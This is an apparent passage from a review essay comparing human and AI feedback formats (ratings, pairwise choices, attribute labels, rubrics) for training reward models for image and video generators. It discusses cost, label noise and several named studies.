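The two kinds of feedback in their experiment also cost different amounts. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 24,600 ratings cost \$150, and its 46,500 choices cost \$600, because the researchers asked about every pair in both orders. Ties made up 47% of the choices, and the reward model couldn't learn from them, which left about as many usable choices as ratings at four times the price. The system trained on ratings might have done better if the researchers had spent \$600 on ratings too.

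Wrong labels in a test make real differences look smaller. If a share $e$ of the test labels are wrong at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e,$$

so the gap between two models shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$. With 10% wrong labels, a true lead of 5 points appears as 4. Kan and colleagues found mismatched images and incorrect preferences in GenAI-Bench, a common test for image reward models. As the formula predicts, the advantage of writing a rubric was larger on the verified version.

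Researchers can avoid circularity by measuring something that neither format recorded. Sun and colleagues did this by testing whether generated images of bone marrow cells helped a program identify real cells. A result can also be convincing if it goes against the bias of the test. The judges in the designer study chose between two screens, which should have favoured the generator trained on choices, yet that generator came last. This study is the closest to a fair test of the formats because it also held the designers and their time constant, but the judges belonged to the research team.

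### The two-stage reward model

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, tested directly whether detailed labels lead to better reward models for images. They used a *concept bottleneck model*, which works in two stages. The first stage, $f$, predicts a list of attributes from the image and prompt $x$. The second stage, $g$, combines the predictions into one score:

$$f(x) = (a_1, \ldots, a_M), \qquad g(a_1,\ldots,a_M)=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{k=1}^{M} w_k a_k\Big).$$

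Each $a_k$ is the predicted chance that the image has attribute $k$, such as being photorealistic, and $w_k$ is its weight. Developers can inspect the predictions and weights to see why an image scored badly. But the second stage receives only the attributes. If the list contained only brightness and photorealism, the model could not account for the missing jump in image A from the river example, however many human judgements it was trained on.

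Collins and colleagues compared this model with a network that predicts the overall score directly. The direct network has the same design as the first stage, with two hidden layers of 256 units.

### Predicting human scores

The first experiment used about 5,000 images that DALL-E and Stable Diffusion had made from more than 1,300 prompts. Nine people had scored each image from 1 to 4 for how satisfied they were with it for use as a phone background, on a T-shirt or in a presentation. Collins and colleagues averaged the scores across these purposes and used a threshold to divide the images into good and bad. They trained on half of the prompts and kept a quarter for testing.

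The detailed labels came from software rather than people. PaLI, a Google model that reads images and text, answered yes/no questions about eight attributes of image quality, such as whether an image was distorted, bright or funny. Another program, VQ², turned each prompt into questions and checked them against the image. For the river prompt, the questions might be whether there is a man and whether he is jumping. The researchers grouped these answers into four further attributes: objects, their properties, actions and relations.

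The measure of success was ROC-AUC, the chance that a reward model scores a randomly chosen good image above a randomly chosen bad one. The direct network did better than the two-stage models, even with the same number of training images. The two-stage models did better with both kinds of attribute than with image quality alone.

The direct network's advantage was even larger at equal cost. The study assumed that every label costs the same, so a budget of 1,300 labels could cover either an overall score for each of 1,300 images or an overall score and twelve attributes for each of 100 images.

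In the comparison at equal numbers of images, both kinds of model learned from the same human scores, and the two-stage models also had the attribute labels, so the result can't mean that the detailed labels contained less information. The two-stage models must have lost information by reducing it to a short list of attributes. A fairer design would train one network to predict the overall score and the attributes as separate outputs, so it could learn from the attributes without depending on them.

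### Choosing between images

Collins and colleagues then used the direct network and the two-stage model with all twelve attributes to select newly generated images, instead of training a generator on each reward, which would take more compute. They chose 194 pairs in which one model strongly favoured one image and the other model favoured the other. Three people judged which image in each pair they preferred overall and, in separate tasks, which had more of each quality attribute.

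| Question | Direct model's image | Two-stage model's image | Unsure | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 25.6% | 24.9% | 49.5% | 52.7 s |
| More distorted | 36.9% | 31.8% | 31.3% | 56.1 s |
| More photorealistic | 31.1% | 31.4% | 37.5% | 19.4 s |
| Brighter | 30.2% | 26.1% | 43.6% | 18.4 s |
| More visually compelling | 20.6% | 15.8% | 63.6% | 16.2 s |
| More captivating | 18.4% | 19.1% | 62.5% | 20.2 s |
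| More chaotic | 13.7% | 12.4% | 73.9% | 24.1 s |
| More disturbing | 8.2% | 8.6% | 83.2% | 19.2 s |
| Funnier | 0.5% | 0.9% | 98.6% | 12.8 s |

The two models were nearly tied on overall preference, so the direct network's better predictions did not visibly improve image selection. With 582 votes, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so either model could still have a modest advantage. The direct network's images were more often judged the more distorted but also the more visually compelling, though neither difference is clearly larger than chance.

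The "unsure" column is a reason to be selective about which detailed feedback to collect. Asking which image was funnier produced almost no information, and asking which was more disturbing produced little. The results might differ for other images. A set of cartoons, for example, would presumably contain more jokes.

The assumption of equal cost per label overstated the cost of most attribute labels. Judging all eight attributes took 186 seconds, about 3.5 times as long as one overall choice rather than eight times. Distortion was the exception, perhaps because people had to search the whole image for it. These times come from comparing pairs in separate tasks, and an annotator who answered several questions about one pair would probably need less time for each. Lower costs for attribute labels would not reverse the first experiment's result, however, because the direct network also did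 better when cost was ignored.

### A target with known attributes

People may have judged the images by qualities that the twelve attributes didn't cover. To test this, Collins and colleagues replaced the human scores with a rule they wrote. The rule was a decision tree that checked whether PaLI had labelled an image photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic, and rated the image good or bad without using the prompt.

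A two-stage model trained on these three attributes predicted the tree's output better than the direct network did. Adding the other attributes made little difference. When the model received only attributes outside the tree, its accuracy fell sharply, and it relied on related attributes, such as "captivating" in place of "visually compelling".

Detailed feedback can therefore help if the developer knows which details matter. Based on the times in the table, judging the tree's three attributes takes about 60 seconds, only 13% longer than making one overall choice. The second stage also needs some overall judgements, but it has few weights to learn. VisionReward, which combines its answers in a similar way, needed only a few hundred pairs to reach reasonable accuracy.

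The experiment favored the attribute labels, though. PaLI's answers determined the correct verdict exactly, so the labels contained no errors. Human annotators would make mistakes when labeling each attribute, and no one knows the exact rule behind a human preference.

### What limits the study

The most serious limitation of the first experiment is its reliance on PaLI for the detailed labels. Collins and colleagues didn't measure how well PaLI's answers matched human judgements of the same attributes, so the labels may have been poor. The experiment therefore can't establish that detailed *human* feedback is a bad use of money. The human scores were also averaged across purposes, which hides cases where a picture suits a T-shirt but not a presentation.

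The reward models also couldn't learn to detect features missing from their inputs. These inputs were numerical descriptions of the images and prompts from older networks, and training didn't change those networks. If the description of image B contained no trace of the malformed hand, labelling the image as distorted could not help the model detect malformed hands in other images. This may also explain why no model predicted the decision tree's output perfectly, even with the right attributes.

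The second stage adds up weighted attributes, so it can't represent an attribute whose effect changes from picture to picture, such as brightness, which may improve a beach scene but spoil a night scene. The direct network could learn such exceptions, which gave it an advantage unrelated to the labels. Liang and colleagues' model for RichHF-18K had neither a bottleneck nor machine-made labels, but they didn't compare it with a model trained on overall scores that took the same annotation time to collect.

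### Six formats in simulated environments

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared more formats by simulating the annotator. They used ten environments from reinforcement learning research, including simulated robots that learn to walk and cars that merge into traffic. The true reward is known in each one, so a program could produce six kinds of feedback from it:

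- a rating from 1 to 10 for a short stretch of behaviour;
- a comparison of two stretches;
- a demonstration by an expert program;
- a correction, in which the expert continues from the same starting point and does better;
- a description, which gives the average reward for a group of similar situations;
- a comparison of two such descriptions.

The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, usually with 10,000 examples, and then trained new agents on its rewards. Other formats matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions usually did best, but demonstrations beat them in one swimming task. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, descriptions were more robust than ratings and comparisons.

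These results compare equal numbers of labels, not equal costs. A person can compare two short clips in seconds but may be unable to demonstrate how a robot with many joints should walk. Descriptions had a further advantage because each gave the true average reward for a group of situations. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is hard to collect from people. The simulation is better evidence about what a reward model can learn from each format than about which format is the best value for money.

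It also showed that a reward model's accuracy, measured by its correlation with the true reward, poorly predicted how well the trained agent performed. In the Humanoid environment, agents came close to the expert's performance with rewards that correlated rather weakly with the true ones, whereas in the Ant environment a highly correlated reward led to weak performance. If image generators behave similarly, comparing feedback formats requires training the generator and judging its output.

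Combining all six formats gave mixed results. Metz and colleagues averaged the six reward models' predictions, and in one version gave more weight to models that were more certain. The combination equalled the best single format for one simulated robot, HalfCheetah, but did no better than the average format for another, Walker2d. *MAVRL* (2026) instead trains on several formats jointly, using Bayes' rule. If $D_1,\ldots,D_K$ are the sets of feedback and $r$ is a possible reward function, then

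$$p(r\mid D_1,\ldots,D_K)\;\propto\;p(r)\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(D_k\mid r).$$

Each factor $p(D_k\mid r)$ is the likelihood that people would give feedback $D_k$ if $r$ were their true reward, so developers don't have to set weights for the formats by hand. *MAVRL* reports more accurate rewards and more robust agents on reinforcement learning benchmarks. The method depends on a correct assumption about how people produce each kind of feedback.

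### Scores and choices for current generators

Two studies of recent image and video generators reach opposite conclusions on the simpler question of whether to collect scores or pairwise choices. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares a reward model trained on scores from 1 to 5 with one trained on choices between two images, using each to tune an image generator. It reports better texture and fewer faults with scores, and attributes this to the extra information in a score.

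According to the report, the comparison isolates the effect of the training method because both sets of images came from the same pool of generators. But the annotators had different instructions. Those who gave scores judged quality and fidelity, while those who made choices had to consider the match with the prompt first, then distortion, then texture and beauty. The prompts also differed, and the report doesn't give the cost of either dataset. The evidence consists of images for three prompts. The report does give ratings for the finished system from a public arena where people vote between images. Its gain of 78 Elo points corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons with the original model. A similar vote between the two reward-trained generators would have been much more informative than three examples.

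*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) had better data for the comparison, because the same annotators gave both scores and choices. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the choices was consistently more accurate than a model trained to predict the scores, and remained so as the dataset grew. Annotators could often see a small difference between two videos they had scored the same. However, if accuracy means predicting which video people prefer, the test favours the model trained on choices because it has the same format as that model's training data.

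Neither study equalised the annotators' time, and doing so can change the answer. In Zhao and colleagues' study of paintings, the average correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.739 for comparisons and 0.621 for ratings. But the comparisons took each expert about 7 hours and the ratings about 28 minutes. By the standard formula for averaged judgements, the mean of two experts' ratings would have a reliability of

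$$\frac{2\times 0.621}{1+0.621}\approx 0.77,$$

slightly above that of one expert's comparisons, for less than an hour of work in total. On this estimate, ratings were the better purchase in that study. A leaner set of comparisons could narrow the gap. When the researchers discarded some of an AI model's comparisons of the same paintings, the ranking hardly changed until they had removed well over half.

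### Labels from AI models

In 2023, Bansal and colleagues paid about 0.6 cents per rating from GPT-3.5-Turbo. AI models have made detailed labels so cheap that comparing feedback at equal cost may matter less, if these labels can replace human ones. Whether they can depends on how well they agree with people, and the usual measures can overstate that agreement.

In Bansal and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with the majority of three people on 60.5% of choices, about two percentage points less than a fourth person did. But the measure gives half a point when only one of the two verdicts is a tie. If 31% of the majority's verdicts were ties, as in their human data, a judge that always answered "equal" would score about 65%, more than either GPT-3.5-Turbo or the fourth person. GPT-3.5-Turbo called ties much more often than people did. Its ratings differed from the human average by 0.9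 points, compared with 1.08 for another person's, but it gave mostly 5s and 6s out of 7, and staying near the middle keeps such differences small.

Even a model that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other may be a worse source of training data. Much of the error in human labels is random, and training on many labels averages it out. A model tends to repeat the same mistake. If a labeller has a constant error $b$ and a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error of the average of $n$ labels is

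$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Suppose people have $b=0$ and $\sigma=1$, while a model has $b=0.7$ and no random error. The model's squared error is 0.49, which is lower than one person's 1.00 but higher than the 0.33 from averaging three people's labels. Buying more labels from the model doesn't reduce its error. People can also share a bias, and some of their disagreement is taste, not error. Some of a model's constant errors are easy to detect. For example, *PosterReward* (2026), a study of graphic design, warns that the order in which several images are presented can affect how AI models rank them. Developers can check for this by changing the order.

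Newer models follow expert taste more closely but still fall short of the experts. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open vision-language model, on their Chinese paintings. Its scores correlated on average at 0.504 with a ranking based on the experts' comparisons and ratings. They then had the model compare unlabelled paintings, converted its choices into scores, and trained it to predict these scores from a single painting. The correlation rose to 0.709, within 0.04 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best commercial model they tested. Training on the model's own raw scores gave only 0.557, so the model, like the experts, judged paintings more reliably by comparing them than by scoring them.

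For comparison, individual experts' rankings correlated with their panel's at 0.777 to 0.923, though each expert's judgements had helped to form the panel's ranking. The model's result is also slightly inflated, because the researchers selected the version that correlated best with the experts. The training itself used no human labels, so the improvement came from making better use of information already available to the model.

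AI labels are more reliable for some questions than for others. In *RubricRL*, annotators nearly always agreed with o4-mini's verdicts on the checklist items, most of which concern things anyone can check, such as the number of objects. But GPT-4o did worse than chance at predicting professional writers' preferences. A developer could therefore use AI models to label visible facts and spend the budget for human labels on overall preference and taste.

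Kan and colleagues' RubricRM divides the work in roughly this way. It added machine-written rubrics to human choices and became more accurate without further human annotation. A test of rich human feedback now has to show that human critiques or rubrics beat human choices with detail added by an AI model, including the extra choices that the money saved can pay for.
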